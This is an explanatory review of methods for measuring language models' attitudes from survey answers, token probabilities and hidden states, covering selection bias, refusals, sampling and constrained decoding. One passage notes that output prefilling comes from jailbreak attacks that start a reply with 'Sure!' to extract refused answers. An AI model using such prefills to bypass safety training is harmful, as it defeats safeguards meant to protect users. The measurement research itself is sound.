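# Measuring a language model's attitudes from its answers and from its internal representations

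## What can be measured when a model is asked for its attitude

A large language model is a program that continues text by computing how likely each possible next word is, given the words so far. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT run on such models. Their replies to questions about politics, religion, work and family often lean one way, so researchers have begun to measure these leanings much as pollsters measure the public's. An attitude here means a leaning for or against something (a policy, a value, an outcome). Using the word does not imply that a model has beliefs or feelings. Researchers can measure an attitude from the model's answer to a question or from the numbers inside the model while it processes the question.

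Researchers first measured models' attitudes by asking questions, and from about 2022 they gave models questionnaires written for humans. *Revisiting LLM Value Probing Strategies* (Shen, Singh and colleagues, 2025) describes early work by Johnson and colleagues, who in 2022 fed texts to OpenAI's GPT-3 and compared the values in its output with national answers to the World Values Survey, which asks people around the world what they want out of life. In the same year Argyle and colleagues described voters to GPT-3 and had it answer an American election survey in their place, a method they named "silicon sampling". Researchers soon questioned what such answers meant. *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (Nguyen and Ahmad, 2026) reviews this history and cites two warnings from 2024. Bisbee and colleagues found that simulated answers can match a population's averages and still be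 unreliable for statistical inference, and Abdurahman and colleagues found that models' answers vary too little and fail to reproduce the links between traits that psychologists see in people.

### One question about family

One question from the World Values Survey illustrates the difficulties. The interviewer hands the respondent a card and, for each item on a list that starts with family, asks them to "indicate how important it is in your life". The options are "Very important", "Rather important", "Not very important" and "Not at all important", which the interviewer codes from 1 to 4. Interviewers must read the text exactly as written and explain that there are no right or wrong answers. They may record a "don't know" but may not offer it as an option.

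Most people choose the first option, but the share who do varies from place to place. The Czech and Iraqi figures below come from IHSN's *World Values Survey* (2023), part of a catalogue of survey data, and the pooled figures come from IHSN's *important in life* (2013). All are raw counts of interviews, not population estimates.

| Sample | Very important | Rather important | Not very important | Not at all important |
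|---|---|---|---|---|
| Czechia, 2022 | 79.2% | 16.2% | 3.7% | 0.9% |
| Iraq, 2018 | 97.3% | 2.3% | 0.5% | 0% |
| Many countries, 1981–2008 | 89.7% | 9.1% | 1.0% | 0.2% |

Researchers usually shorten a survey item when they give it to a model. *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas* (2026), for example, uses "How important is Family in your life?", followed by the four numbered options in brackets.

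### From the question to the reply

Suppose the prompt contains this question, with the options labelled A to D, and stops where the answer should begin. The model first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. It then looks up each token in a table and replaces it with a list of numbers, called the token's input vector. Sizes vary widely between models. *On the Multi-Index, Multi-Rate, and Multi-Phase Dynamics of Decoder-Only Language Models* (2026) gives an example with a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens and vectors of 768 numbers, while the model in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) has vectors of 4,096 numbers and 32 layers.

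A layer is a round of computation with two parts. Attention brings in information from earlier positions in the text, and a feed-forward network then processes the result at each position. Both parts add their output to the existing vector, as *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) sets out, so the vector builds up from layer to layer. The vector for one token position after a given layer is a hidden state. A prompt of forty tokens in a 32-layer model produces 1,280 hidden states, and a researcher could in principle measure any of them. Researchers usually choose the last position because attention brings in nothing from later positions, so only the last one can draw on the whole question. The hidden state at the word "family", for example, is computed without the answer options, which come later in the prompt.

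From the hidden state at that last position, after the final layer, the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary:

logits = U h

Here h is the hidden state, a column of d numbers, which most models rescale once more before this step. U is the unembedding matrix, a table with one row for each token in the vocabulary and d columns. Multiplying a row by h gives that token's score, its logit. A second formula turns the logits into probabilities:

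p = softmax(logits / T)

Softmax converts the logits into a list p with one probability per token. It divides each logit by the temperature T, a positive number that the user can set, takes the exponential, and then divides each exponential by the sum of them all. For a token v with logit z(v), p(v) = exp(z(v) / T) / Σ exp(z(w) / T), where the sum runs over every token w in the vocabulary. The probabilities are therefore all positive and add up to one.

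Some invented numbers make the role of T clearer. Say the logits for A, B, C and D are 4, 2, 1 and 0, and ignore all other tokens. At T = 1 the probabilities are about 83, 11, 4 and 2 per cent. At T = 0.5 option A rises to 98 per cent, and at T = 2 it falls to 58. The order of the options never changes. (T = 0, which the formula does not allow, is shorthand for always taking the likeliest token.)

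Changing the temperature has little effect when one option already holds nearly all the probability. *The Limits of Simulated Societies* (Ziaei, 2026) tested this on Tulu 3, a 70-billion-parameter model, further trained on World Values Survey answers. Raising the temperature from 0 to 1 changed only 3.7 per cent of the model's 10,000 answers. Ziaei did not inspect the logits, but this figure implies that the most likely answer held roughly 96 per cent of the probability on average.

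Finally, a decoding rule picks one token, the model appends it to the text, and the whole computation runs again for the next token. The first token may be A, B, C or D, or it may begin a refusal or a sentence about how much families differ.

### Where to take the reading

Researchers can take a measurement, or readout, at three points on this path: the hidden state, the token probabilities and the generated text. *Rethinking LLM Bias Probing Using Lessons from the Social Sciences* (Morehouse, Swaroop and Pan, 2025) describes the same division in research on social bias, where the three types are usually called embedding-based, probability-based and generated text-based.

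Each step loses information, as the thousands of numbers in the hidden state become four label probabilities and then one printed answer. Shen and colleagues give the example of an option with a probability of 10 per cent, which five samples at a temperature of 0.7 will miss entirely 81 per cent of the time. In those cases, a researcher who reads only the text would conclude that the model never gives that answer. However, the text is what users see, and it needs the least interpretation. Hidden states have no labels, so a researcher who wants to measure an attitude from them has to add a probe, which is a small classifier or a single direction that converts the vector into a score. Access is also limited, because the companies behind closed models such as ChatGPT do not release hidden states or full token probabilities.

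The word "embedding" has three meanings here. It can mean a token's input vector, which the model looks up in a table and which is the same for "family" in every prompt. It can mean a hidden state, which depends on the text so far. Or it can mean the output of a separate text-embedding model, which converts a finished text into a vector for comparison with other texts. *TFDP* (Singh, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2025) uses the word in more than one way. It contrasts "embedding-level" tests of a model's internal encodings with tests of its output, then scores the output with a separate embedding model, NV-Embed-v2. A vector from a separate embedding model shows how that model represents the reply "Very important" and does not directly measure the state of the model that wrote the reply. From here on, an embedding-level measurement always means one that reads hidden states.

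### Three targets

Choosing a readout does not settle what is being measured. A researcher may want to know what the model tends to say to users, what it predicts a described person would say, or what information it encodes, whether or not it reaches the reply. Studies have shifted between these questions from early on. In *Assessing Cross-Cultural Alignment between ChatGPT and Human Societies* (2023), Cao and colleagues asked ChatGPT how important interesting work is "for an average American". ChatGPT cited "various surveys and studies" and chose the top option. That answer is a prediction about Americans, and a model could make it correctly regardless of what it tends to recommend to users.

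On the family question, results from a single model, OpenAI's GPT-4o from 2024, varied widely with how it was asked. Ziaei gave the model descriptions of real respondents, thirty from each of twelve countries, and told it to answer as each person would. Each description was about sixty words long and covered age, sex, country, religion, trust and general outlook. Ziaei then divided the standard deviation of the model's answers by that of the humans' answers, so a ratio of 1 means that the model's answers varied as much as the humans' did. The ratio was 0.00 because the model gave almost everyone the same answer. It rose only to 0.10 when Ziaei told the model to answer as one randomly drawn person who fits the description, and not to give the most typical answer. When Ziaei instead asked the model to state a probability for each option, and drew one answer per respondent from those probabilities,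 the answers varied about twice as much as the humans' did, with a ratio of 2.02.

So the population GPT-4o predicts has no dissenters, very few, or far too many, depending on the request, although all three requests ask for a prediction about described people. None of them shows how GPT-4o would answer a user who asked the question without describing anybody. Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues (2026), in *Emulate or Estimate?*, separate two ways of making such predictions: emulation (answer as a person, then add up the answers) and estimation (state the population's distribution directly). They compared three base models, which have only learned to continue text, with versions that developers had trained further to act as assistants, on 59 economic questions from the Pew Research Center. The base models were better at emulation in every pair. The assistants were generally better at estimation,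 though the smallest pair was nearly level. In the largest pair, the error (how far probability must move along the answer scale to match the human distribution) was 0.443 for the base model and 0.643 for the assistant in emulation, and 0.460 and 0.347 in estimation. One explanation they offer is that an assistant asked to play a Republican is a character playing a character, which reduces the variety of its answers. They also allow that the extra training may make output less varied in general.

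Accuracy would not have revealed the problem on the family question. GPT-4o matched the real respondent about 90 per cent of the time in Ziaei's full test, but a rule that always prints "Very important" would do about as well, because nearly every respondent gives that answer. The same lack of variation is a bigger problem on questions where people differ. When asked whether a man may justifiably beat his wife, GPT-4o again showed no variation in its answers, although Kenyan respondents averaged 3.44 on a scale where 1 means never and 10 means always.

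Nobody outside OpenAI can check what GPT-4o encodes about families, so evidence on the third target comes from open models. *Reading Between the Tokens* (Ball, Allmendinger and colleagues, 2026) used internal components tied to political parties in seven models to make forecasts, then compared these with voter surveys from six national elections. The forecasts from internal components were often closer to the surveys than the models' next-token probabilities were, but the improvement varied by country, party and type of voter description.

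A model can encode information about an answer without leaning towards it. *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions* (2025) describes two probes on the same hidden states, one for the correct answer to a question and one for the answer the model is about to give. The second often exceeded 90 per cent accuracy. The same vector can encode both answers, even when they differ. The family question has no correct answer to train on, so a researcher must choose a target for the probe, such as the option the model is about to print or the option most Czechs would pick. A successful probe for either would show that the hidden states encode that option, but would not establish that the model itself leans towards family.

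### Reliability and validity

Psychologists judge questionnaires by their reliability and validity, and both standards also apply to measurements of models. A measurement is reliable if it gives the same result when something irrelevant changes, such as the random seed or the politeness of the instruction. It is valid if it measures what the researcher claims it measures. Validity requires reliability, but a reliable measurement can easily be invalid. For example, Shen and colleagues imagine a scoring rule that gives every option the same probability whatever the question, so its results would be perfectly stable but measure nothing.

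To measure reliability, Nguyen and Ahmad gave twelve models ten survey questions on topics such as happiness, national pride and abortion, using ten random seeds and thirty wordings of the instruction. For each model and question, they added the standard deviation across seeds to the standard deviation across wordings, then divided the sum by the standard deviation of the models' average answers. A ratio above 1 means the noise is larger than the typical difference between models. The ratio exceeded 1 in 49 of 117 usable cases, and for GPT-4o on six of the ten questions.

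If all models agree, as they probably would about family, the differences between them are tiny, and even slight noise makes the ratio high enough to fail the test. A high ratio therefore shows that the question cannot rank models, but it doesn't establish that their answers are unstable. The instructions also told every model that it was a human being, so the results describe how models answer when playing a human respondent.

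Validity is harder to test because nobody has the true value to compare with. One approach is to check whether the answer predicts other responses. For the family question, Shen and colleagues used situations such as a spouse proposing to take elderly parents into the home, and had models rate two responses, preparing a room or suggesting a nearby care home. If "Very important" reflected a general leaning, models that gave that answer should rate preparing a room higher. Across all the value questions, the correlations between answers and ratings were mostly weak, between 0.1 and 0.3, and for some smaller models they were absent or negative. The test itself may explain part of the weakness, since GPT-4 models wrote and screened the situations, and a person can care deeply about family and still prefer the care home.

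Surveys of people show a similar gap. Morehouse and colleagues note that 62 per cent of White respondents report liking White and Black people equally, and attribute this partly to social desirability, the habit of giving the acceptable answer. Psychologists responded with indirect measures such as reaction-time tests. Training a language model to give acceptable replies changes the whole network, including its hidden states, so measuring those states does not avoid the effects of training in the way that indirect tests are meant to avoid social desirability. Morehouse and colleagues restrict their framework to outputs because it is hard to predict how a pattern in the embeddings will affect the text. Singh and colleagues also caution that tests of internal representations may not reflect observable behaviour, and that measures based on token probabilities often correlate better with bias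 in the text a model writes.

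## Scoring the answer options by their token probabilities

First-token scoring is the quickest way to measure an attitude from token probabilities. The researcher ends the prompt with "Answer:", runs the model once and, before it writes anything, looks up how likely each option label (A, B, C or D) is to come next. *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2024) traces the standard version to Santurkar and colleagues, who used it in 2023 to compare models with American opinion polls.

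The four labels hold only part of the probability, because every other token in the vocabulary gets some too. Researchers therefore rescale the labels so that they add up to one:

p(A) = P(A) / (P(A) + P(B) + P(C) + P(D))

Here P is the model's probability over its whole vocabulary, and p is the figure the researcher reports. Applying softmax to only the four labels' logits gives the same result.

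Rescaling can hide how often a model refuses to answer. Suppose that on the family question a model gives A, B, C and D probabilities of 0.03, 0.01, 0.006 and 0.004, and gives the remaining 0.95 to "I", the first word of a refusal such as "I don't have personal views". The labels add up to 0.05, so first-token scoring gives 60 per cent for A ("Very important"), 20 for B, 12 for C and 8 for D. A second model that put 0.60, 0.20, 0.12 and 0.08 on the labels would get the same scores, even though it would always answer and the first model would refuse 19 times out of 20.

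The total probability on the labels would distinguish these two models, and it is easy to report. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) computes both a raw and a rescaled probability for the chosen letter, and notes that rescaling removes the probability assigned to other tokens. Commercial services make the total harder to check because they return only the few most likely tokens. *Representational Equality in Cross-country Value Simulation* (2026) uses the valid labels among the top 20 tokens, fills in any missing ones from the leftover probability, and gives every option an equal share if it finds no valid label. Under that last rule, a near-certain refusal would count as a perfectly balanced opinion instead of a missing answer.

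### Answer prefixes and whole options

Researchers can get more probability onto the labels by writing the start of the model's reply. Shen and colleagues used the prefix "Certainly! I would select option". Researchers then read P(A | question, prefix), the probability of A given the question and the prefix.

In *Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling*, Cappelletti, Poppi and colleagues (2025) measured how often the most likely token in the whole vocabulary was a valid answer label. The figures below are for MMLU, a large set of exam questions in 57 subjects. The number before "B" in a model's name is its size in billions of parameters.

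| Model | Valid label first, no prefix | Valid label first, with prefix |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 9.5% | 99.3% |
| Qwen-2-7B | 85.9% | 97.0% |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 27.6% | 61.9% |
| Phi-4-14B | 10.7% | 41.2% |

The prefix nearly solved the problem for two models but only half solved it for the others. On a set of questions about social situations, Mistral-Nemo produced slightly fewer valid labels with the prefix than without it.

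A prefix also changes what the researcher measures. Cappelletti and colleagues borrowed the technique from attacks on safety training, in which an attacker starts the reply with "Sure!" to get an answer that the model would otherwise refuse. In the invented example, a prefix would show which label the model picks once it has agreed to answer. That may be what a researcher wants when the model is predicting a described person's reply. But if the researcher wants to measure what the model tends to say to users, the result leaves out the 95 per cent of cases in which the model would have declined.

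Sequence scoring drops the reliance on a single letter and scores the text of each option, such as "A. Very important". For an option of n tokens, the perplexity is

PPL = (P(t1) × P(t2 | t1) × … × P(tn | t1 … tn−1))^(−1/n)

and the reported probability of option i is

p(i) = (1/PPL(i)) / Σ (1/PPL(j))

where the sum runs over all the options. The inverse of the perplexity is the geometric mean of the token probabilities, so a long option does not lose merely because it multiplies more numbers together. If every option is one token long, the formula reduces to first-token scoring.

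The averaging has side effects, as the invented example shows. Suppose the label probabilities are the same as before, each word and the full stop count as one token, and the model, once it has printed a letter, copies the rest of the option with a probability of 0.95 per token. "A. Very important" then has four tokens and "D. Not at all important" has six. First-token scoring gave the four options 60, 20, 12 and 8 per cent, while sequence scoring gives them 28, 21, 24 and 27. The tokens after the letter are easy to predict, which brings the four scores closer together, and the longest option gains most because it has the most of these tokens. Option D ends up almost level with A, although the model is far less likely to begin a reply with D.

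### Letters, positions and spaces

Models also favour some options because of their position or the letter beside them. Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2023) named this "selection bias" in *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors* and measured it in 20 models on three sets of questions with known answers. On 1,000 MMLU questions in which each letter was correct 250 times, llama-30B chose A 34.6 per cent of the time and D 15.8 per cent, while OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo favoured C, choosing it 32.3 per cent of the time. Across the full benchmark, llama-30B's accuracy rose from 53.1 to 68.2 per cent when the researchers moved every correct answer to A, and fell to 41.2 per cent when they moved them all to D.

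The model may produce this pattern because it gives the token "A" a high probability whatever option it labels, or because it favours the option that comes first. A normally labels the first option, so Zheng and colleagues ran two tests to separate these explanations. In one they shuffled the letters, so that A could label any option in the list, and in the other they removed the letters. They calculated the model's accuracy separately for each of the four letters, using the questions where that letter was correct, and took the standard deviation of the four accuracies. For GPT-3.5-turbo on MMLU, it was 5.5 points normally, 5.1 with shuffled letters and 1.0 with no letters.

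That suggests the letters are the main cause, although removing them also changed how the answer was read, because GPT-3.5-turbo then had to write out the whole option. Preferences for a position were less regular. For example, they remained strong in llama-30B but were marginal in the smaller llama-13B.

Selection bias shows up as lost accuracy in an exam, but attitude questions have no correct answers, so the bias affects the result unnoticed. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues put 25 questions from the 2019 American Community Survey, a yearly survey by the US Census Bureau, to 43 models. One question asks whether "this person" has given birth in the past 12 months. In their illustration, a model shown "A. Yes, B. No" gives A a probability of 0.82 and B 0.11. With the options swapped, it gives A 0.80 and B 0.15. When each pair of probabilities is rescaled to sum to 1, "Yes" gets 88 per cent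 in the first order and 16 per cent in the second.

All 43 models were substantially biased toward or against the letter A, and the bias was strongest in models of a few billion parameters or fewer. It persisted when the researchers also moved the letter A away from the top of the list, which fits what Zheng and colleagues found. Each model also spread its probability about equally widely on the question about sex and the one about giving birth, although Americans divide almost evenly on the first and nearly all answer "No" to the second.

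The choice of which token to read for each answer letter can matter just as much. Most models have one token for "D" and another for "D" with a space in front of it (numbers 35 and 423 in Llama 3.1's vocabulary). After "Answer:" a model normally continues with the version that includes the space, so a researcher who reads the bare letter may be scoring a token the model would hardly ever print. Some researchers put the space in the prompt and read the bare letter, while others leave the space out and read the combined token. *Mind the Gap* (2025) compared the two conventions in 15 models. The choice shifted accuracy by as much as 11 per cent and changed which model came first on MMLU. The combined token almost always gave better results. The effect can be larger for attitudes. Shen and colleagues found that switching between the two variants could change the top answer on more than half of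 the survey questions, so they included both in their main experiments.

### When the reply departs from the first token

Even a correctly read label may differ from the answer the model then writes. The reply may open with "Sure", or with "A" as an ordinary word, as in Cappelletti and colleagues' example "A possible answer could be C".

Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *My Answer is C*, measured how often this happens with opinions. They asked six chat models 414 questions on public issues from Pew Research Center surveys. Each question appeared in ten random option orders and under four instructions, which ranged from a plain request to select one option to a demand that the reply start with a single letter. To interpret the written replies, they trained a classifier on hand-labelled examples, and it was 99 per cent accurate.

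The most likely answer label differed from the written answer in up to 66.2 per cent of cases for the smallest Llama 2 chat model, a figure that fell to 13.3 per cent for the largest. Refusals caused much of the disagreement (the smallest model refused up to 51.4 per cent of the questions), but a considerable part remained when the model did answer. Stricter instructions reduced the disagreement in five of the six models, while showing an example of the answer format mostly increased it. The example ended in "Answer: C", and with it the largest Llama 2 model had C as its most likely label about 85 per cent of the time, compared with 32.1 per cent under the strictest instruction. Its written answers were spread more evenly across the options.

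The same group then tested whether written answers or first-token answers change less when a question is altered in irrelevant ways. In *Look at the Text* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2024), they added typos to MMLU questions, swapped words, reordered the options and inserted extra ones such as "I don't know". Written answers were more stable in models where the two kinds of answer often disagreed. In Gemma-7b, they disagreed in 56.8 per cent of cases, and the written answers had less selection bias than the first-token answers had even after a statistical correction for it. In Mistral-7b, they disagreed in only 10.2 per cent of cases and were about equally stable. Part of the problem with first-token answers was that Llama 2 opens its replies with a space and Gemma usually opens with "Answer:", but reading the second or third token instead helped only slightly.

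Newer evidence is mixed. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) compared the most probable answer label with the written answer for two versions of the open model OLMo-2, and the two matched about 99 per cent of the time on four question-answering sets. One version had no assistant training and the other had only the first stage of it. The questions were also factual, which gives a model little reason to refuse. The result shows that the label and the written answer can agree, but the study did not test fully trained assistants on questions about abortion or immigration.

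Simple first-token scoring does not work for reasoning models, because they write out their working before they answer. *The Self-Correction Illusion* (2026) excluded them from its first-token measurements because their first token is always part of a trained opening such as "Okay". A researcher can instead score the answer label after the working ends, but the probabilities then depend on the working the model wrote in that run, so one run no longer gives the whole distribution.

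### The case for probabilities, and its limits

Researchers accept these risks because a single run of the model gives an option's probability with no sampling error. If the true probability is 10 per cent, estimating it from written replies with a standard error of three percentage points takes about 100 replies. Needing only one run makes it practical to repeat a survey under hundreds of wordings and orders.

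The advantage is only useful if the model spreads its probability over more than one option, and many assistants put nearly all of it on one. Kang (2026), in *Auditing Question-Order Effects in Large Language Models with the QQ Equality*, gave pairs of yes-or-no questions to Qwen3-4B-Instruct, an open model with assistant training, to see how the first answer affects the second. The rescaled probabilities were close to 0 or 1 for 17 of 18 pairs, and for 7 of 8 when the model played a survey respondent. Swapping which label stood for "yes" changed several of the conclusions. Kang recommends checking for both problems before interpreting such a distribution.

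Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, show that a model can put nearly all its probability on one option. They asked GPT-4o to pick A with 70 per cent probability and B with 30 per cent, and it picked A in all 200 calls. Across several such tasks, the gap between the two highest logits ranged from 3.75 to more than 16. Softmax takes exponentials, so a gap of 14 makes the top option about 1.2 million times as likely as the next.

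The concentration grows with assistant training. In OLMo-2, whose developers released the model at every stage, the distance between the distribution the model was asked to produce and the one it produced (0 for a perfect match, 1 for no overlap) rose from 0.236 before assistant training to 0.321, 0.411 and 0.442 over the successive stages. A probability of 99.9 per cent for "Very important" is weak evidence of a strong attitude, because the same training makes a model almost as one-sided about random draws, where it has no reason to favour any option.

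Base models, which lack this training, spread their probability more widely, but their answers may not reflect the content of the question. When Grief-Albert and colleagues tried first-token scoring on Qwen3 base models, the largest they tested, with 14 billion parameters, gave the answer options nearly equal probabilities. They saw signs of a preference for options in certain positions and switched to written replies for their main comparison.

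### Correcting for letter and order

The usual remedy for selection bias is to ask the question in several orders and average:

p(option) = (1/m) × Σ P(label beside that option in order s)

Here m is the number of orders and the sum runs over them. In the example about giving birth, "Yes" had a probability of 88 per cent in one order and 16 per cent in the other, so the average is 52 per cent. Four options have 24 possible orders, but most researchers use only four, rotating the options one place each time so that each appears once beside each letter.

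Zheng and colleagues proposed a cheaper correction, PriDe. It rests on the assumption that the observed probability is a product:

P(label) ∝ prior(label) × preference(option beside that label)

The prior is the model's preference for the letter itself. Zheng and colleagues estimate it by averaging the logarithm of each letter's probability over the four orders. Each option is paired with each letter once, so the preferences for the options cancel out. In the example above, the prior is 86 per cent for A and 14 per cent for B, and dividing it out gives "Yes" a probability of 54 per cent in both orders. They found that a prior estimated on about 5 per cent of the questions works for the rest, so the correction adds little computation.

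Once this bias is removed, a model may show little preference among the answers. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues averaged over option orders and found that the base models' answers were close to an even split on every census question. GPT-4's answers came nearest to those of real Americans, but they were closer to the census than to an even split on only 6 of the 25 questions. This is a problem for studies that ask which social group a model resembles, because the models looked most like whichever group was most evenly divided. The pattern also held on about 1,500 questions from American opinion polls and about 2,300 from international surveys, including the World Values Survey.

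An even split after averaging does not establish that a model is neutral. A model that always picks A, regardless of its content, also produces an even split, because each option is labeled A equally often. Even splits on the census items are also ambiguous for another reason: the model has no information about who "this person" is, so an even split is a defensible guess.

*One Bias Score, Two Factors* (Ok, Park and Lee, 2026) splits an overall bias score into how often the chosen option changes with the order of the options and how unevenly the changing answers fall on the letters. The overall score is exactly the product of the two. The paper also tests corrections on 41 open models and 12 benchmarks. One correction is to ask each question with the options in a given order and in reverse, then multiply each option's two probabilities. The table gives averages for questions with at least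 three options.

| Correction | Change in accuracy when the correct answer moves between letters | Gain in accuracy | Gain in questions answered wrongly in the same way in every order |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.7 points | – | – |
| PriDe | 9.6 points | 0.5 points | 0.3 points |
| Reversed order | 8.2 points | 2.8 points | 6.2 points |
| PriDe, then reversed order | 5.3 points | 2.9 points | 6.6 points |

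PriDe spread the changing answers more evenly across the letters but barely reduced their number. Reversal removed about a third of the changes, partly by making the model give the same wrong answer each time. Researchers can count those cases on an exam, but attitude questions have no correct answers to check against, so an answer that has become stable may still be arbitrary. The changes were concentrated on questions where the top two options were nearly tied, which suggests that changing answers on a survey would often indicate topics on which the model has no clear leaning.

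Reversing the options also leaves some letter bias in place. It adds each letter's bias to that of its mirror image, A with D and B with C. A bias that changes steadily from A to D cancels out, but a bias towards the outer letters over the inner ones remains in full. This matters for survey questions with ordered answers. On the family question, whose options run from "Very important" to "Not at all important", reversal is the only reordering that keeps the scale in sequence. Researchers who want to keep that sequence therefore cannot use reordering to remove a bias towards extreme answers, or towards moderate ones.

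None of these methods deals with refusals, scoring the wrong token for an option's letter, or replies that depart from their first token. In practice, they also leave much of the variation in place. *Survey Response Generation* (Ahnert, Haensch and colleagues, 2025) compared eight response methods and found that those based on token probabilities gave answers that agreed little when the format or order of the options changed.

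### Three methods on the same survey

Shen and colleagues ran the most direct comparison of the scoring methods on attitudes. They gave models 206 questions from the World Values Survey and scored the answers by first-token probability, by sequence probability, and by written text sampled ten times per question at a temperature of 1. The models included Bloomz, Falcon, Mistral, and several sizes of Llama 3 and Qwen2.5, from 3 to 72 billion parameters.

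They compared three versions of the prompt: a plain question, the "Certainly!" prefix, and a solved example about which animal lives in the water. Separately, they reversed the options or replaced the letters with other labels such as 0 to 3. For each pair of versions, they recorded how often the top answer changed and how far the whole distribution moved. The second measure detects shifts that leave the top answer unchanged, such as a move from 10 and 90 per cent to 40 and 60.

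All three methods were sensitive to these changes, and larger models were steadier. Sequence scoring was the most stable overall. When the prompt changed, its distributions moved least in every model, though its top answers changed least only in Bloomz, Falcon and Mistral. That difference would be expected if part of the stability comes from the geometric mean, which flattens every distribution and so limits how far it can move. Neither of the other two methods was consistently steadier than the other across prompts. When the options changed, answers taken from written text were more stable than those taken from first tokens in the Llama and Qwen families.

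The solved example may have added to the variation. Its answer was D, and Wang and colleagues had already found that an example's answer letter can strongly bias the model's first token toward that letter.

Stable scores are of little use if they ignore relevant information, so Shen and colleagues also told the models which of six countries, including the United States and Egypt, to answer for. For most models, first-token scores moved furthest towards that country's real answers. The written answers of Falcon, Mistral and some of the larger models barely changed. Reading probabilities has an advantage over reading text here, because a probability can shift well before a different option becomes the most likely.

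The researchers used the same scores in the test with the elderly parents and the care home. They correlated a model's rating of each action with the probability the model had assigned to the matching end of the survey scale. The correlations were weak under all three scoring methods, mostly 0.1 to 0.3. The highest, at about 0.4, came from the written answers of Qwen's 7- and 14-billion-parameter models.

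A correlation of 0.3 means that the survey score accounts for about 9 per cent of the variation in the ratings. Shen and colleagues averaged the scores over all their prompts and changes to the answer options before this test, so the instability of any single prompt cannot explain much of the correlation's weakness.

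## Generating an answer and turning it into a score

A researcher who reads the answer a model writes does not have to use the first token to represent the whole reply. But the researcher does have to decide how the model selects words, what form the answer must take, how to convert the text into a score, how to handle refusals and how to combine the results.

### Greedy choice and sampling

Greedy decoding always picks the most likely token. A model that gives "Very important" a 51 per cent probability therefore produces the same answer as one that gives it 99 per cent, so greedy decoding exaggerates the top option's lead and hides the other options. Sampling draws each token at random according to its probability, so less likely answers also appear if the researcher draws enough samples.

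Take Shen and colleagues' example of an option with a probability of 10 per cent. At a temperature of 1, each sample misses it with a probability of 0.9, so five samples all miss it with a probability of 0.9^5, or 59 per cent. A temperature of 0.7 first makes the option rarer. If the only alternative has the other 90 per cent, the option's new probability is

0.1^(1/0.7) / (0.1^(1/0.7) + 0.9^(1/0.7)) ≈ 0.037 / (0.037 + 0.860) ≈ 0.042

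and five samples all miss it 81 per cent of the time.

Drawing more samples solves only part of this problem. A researcher needs 29 samples at a temperature of 1, or 71 at 0.7, to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing the 10 per cent option at least once. But at 0.7 the option's expected share of the answers stays at about 4 per cent, however many samples the researcher draws. The researcher can reverse the temperature formula to recover the original 10 per cent, but only if the answer is a single token and the software has not also cut off unlikely tokens.

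Decoding also affects published comparisons between models and people. In *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions*, Libovický (2026) asked models World Values Survey questions in three languages and compared their answers with those of people in five countries. Switching from greedy decoding to sampling significantly changed the results, as did asking for step-by-step reasoning instead of a direct answer. Depending on the setup, the usual method could make models look more or less like people than they are. Libovický recommends dozens of samples per question, which fits the calculation above.

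Ahnert and colleagues also compared greedy decoding with sampling at each model's default temperature and found no clear pattern in accuracy. They scored a single best guess for each described person, and losing the minority answers does little harm in that task.

### Restricting what the model can write

Researchers often force the answer into a fixed form so that a program can read it. In constrained decoding, software checks each step, sets the probability of every token that would break the required form to zero, and rescales the rest:

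q(t) = P(t) / α for a permitted token t, and 0 for any other

Here α is the total probability of the permitted tokens. Reddy, Walker and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs*, call it the feasible mass. If the whole answer is one letter, this is the same rescaling as in first-token scoring, and the ratios between the options stay as they were. For longer answers, the probability of a permitted answer becomes its original probability divided by the product of the α values along its path:

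q(answer) = P(answer) / (α1 × α2 × … × αn)

Different answers have different paths, so the ratios between them can change.

In an invented version of the family question, the model must write out one of the four options. Its first token is "Very" with a probability of 30 per cent, "Rather" with 20 per cent and "Not" with 50 per cent. "Not" is so likely because it usually begins a refusal, "Not something I can judge". After "Not", the refusal has a probability of 98 per cent, while "very" and "at" have 1 per cent each.

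All three opening words are permitted, so the mask changes nothing at the first step, and half of the runs begin with "Not". At the second step, the mask removes the refusal and raises "very" and "at" from 1 to 50 per cent each. The table compares this method with letting the model answer freely, discarding the refusals and rescaling the rest.

| Option | Free answers, refusals discarded | Each token masked in turn |
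|---|---|---|
| Very important | 59% | 30% |
| Rather important | 39% | 20% |
| Not very important | 1% | 25% |
| Not at all important | 1% | 25% |

This model would write "Very important" 60 times as often as "Not very important" without the constraint, but only 1.2 times as often with it. The bias favours options that begin like the answer the constraint forbids, so on this scale a tendency not to answer is scored as indifference to family.

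The same problem occurs in code generation. In *AdapTrack*, Li, Li and colleagues (2025) asked a model to complete a line of code that computes the rank of a matrix. The model's most likely completion, at 57.44 per cent, was matrix_rank, a function missing from the current version of the software, and the second most likely, at 19.21 per cent, was the correct replacement. Constrained decoding raised the probability of matrix_power, which does a different job, from 0.20 to 57.70 per cent because its name starts the same way as the forbidden one. Their remedy goes back and redraws earlier tokens when most continuations turn out to be invalid.

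A constraint can also interfere before the model reaches the answer. Many researchers require JSON, a standard data format, in which the reply must begin with a curly bracket and a field name. A model that would have started with "The answer is" must then continue from an opening to which it assigned a very low probability. In an example from Reddy and colleagues, a model had to solve 3(2x − 1) = 81. It answered 27 under the constraint, but gave the correct answer, 14, when it first wrote a draft without the constraint. On a set of school mathematics problems, drafting first raised the accuracy of a 1-billion-parameter model from 15.2 to 39.0 per cent.

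Constraining a model's output can also help. In *Constrained Decoding*, Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026) compared constrained and free decoding in open models on mathematics and letter puzzles, keeping the prompt and the required format the same. Constrained decoding consistently matched or beat free decoding, with gains of up to 17.4 per cent. They attribute most of the losses in earlier studies to comparisons that also changed the prompt or format.

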